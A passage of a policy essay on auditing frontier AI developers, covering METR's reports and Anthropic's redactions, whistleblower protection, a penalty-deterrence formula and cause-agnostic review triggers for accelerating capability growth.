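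Limits on redaction would let others check the auditor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assured readers that it had noted every case where redacted information was important to its conclusions. After Anthropic's heavier redactions in November, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

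Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them as a way to keep useful methods from rivals. This is a good argument against full publication, since a rule meant to restrain acceleration shouldn't spread the methods that cause it. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government or a second auditor bound to keep it confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena or a limit on redaction would reveal only what the company had written down.

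Whistleblower protection is most useful against schemes that need several people to cooperate, such as hiding a model from inspectors or telling staff to log agents as search tools. It would do little to correct an estimate of AI's share of capability gains, because no employee knows the true figure. Anthropic's researchers, for example, disagreed about what had caused the company's acceleration. Employees who own shares may also hesitate to report something that could lower the company's value, even if the law protects their jobs.

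Penalties deter a calculating developer only if

$$\text{penalty} > \frac{\text{gain from misreporting}}{\text{probability of getting caught}}$$

If misreporting is worth $1 billion to a developer and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine has to exceed $10 billion to deter it. Better logs and audits raise the chance of detection, so a smaller fine would be enough. The law should punish factual misreporting, such as altering logs or failing to declare models, because a prosecutor can prove it. A prosecutor could rarely prove that AI accounted for 80% of a capability gain when the developer had estimated 60%, so most biased estimates would go unpunished.

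Only a trigger that applies regardless of what caused a gain removes the incentive to misreport the cause. For example, a rule could require an outside review whenever a developer's pace reaches twice the baseline. The developer would then gain nothing by crediting the increase to chips or staff. It could still gain by choosing an easy benchmark or hiding its best model, so inspectors would have to choose the tests and see the internal models. The trigger would also apply to a company whose human researchers had an unusually good year. That is acceptable if the result is a review, but a ban triggered in the same way would stop progress that a gain threshold is supposed to allow.
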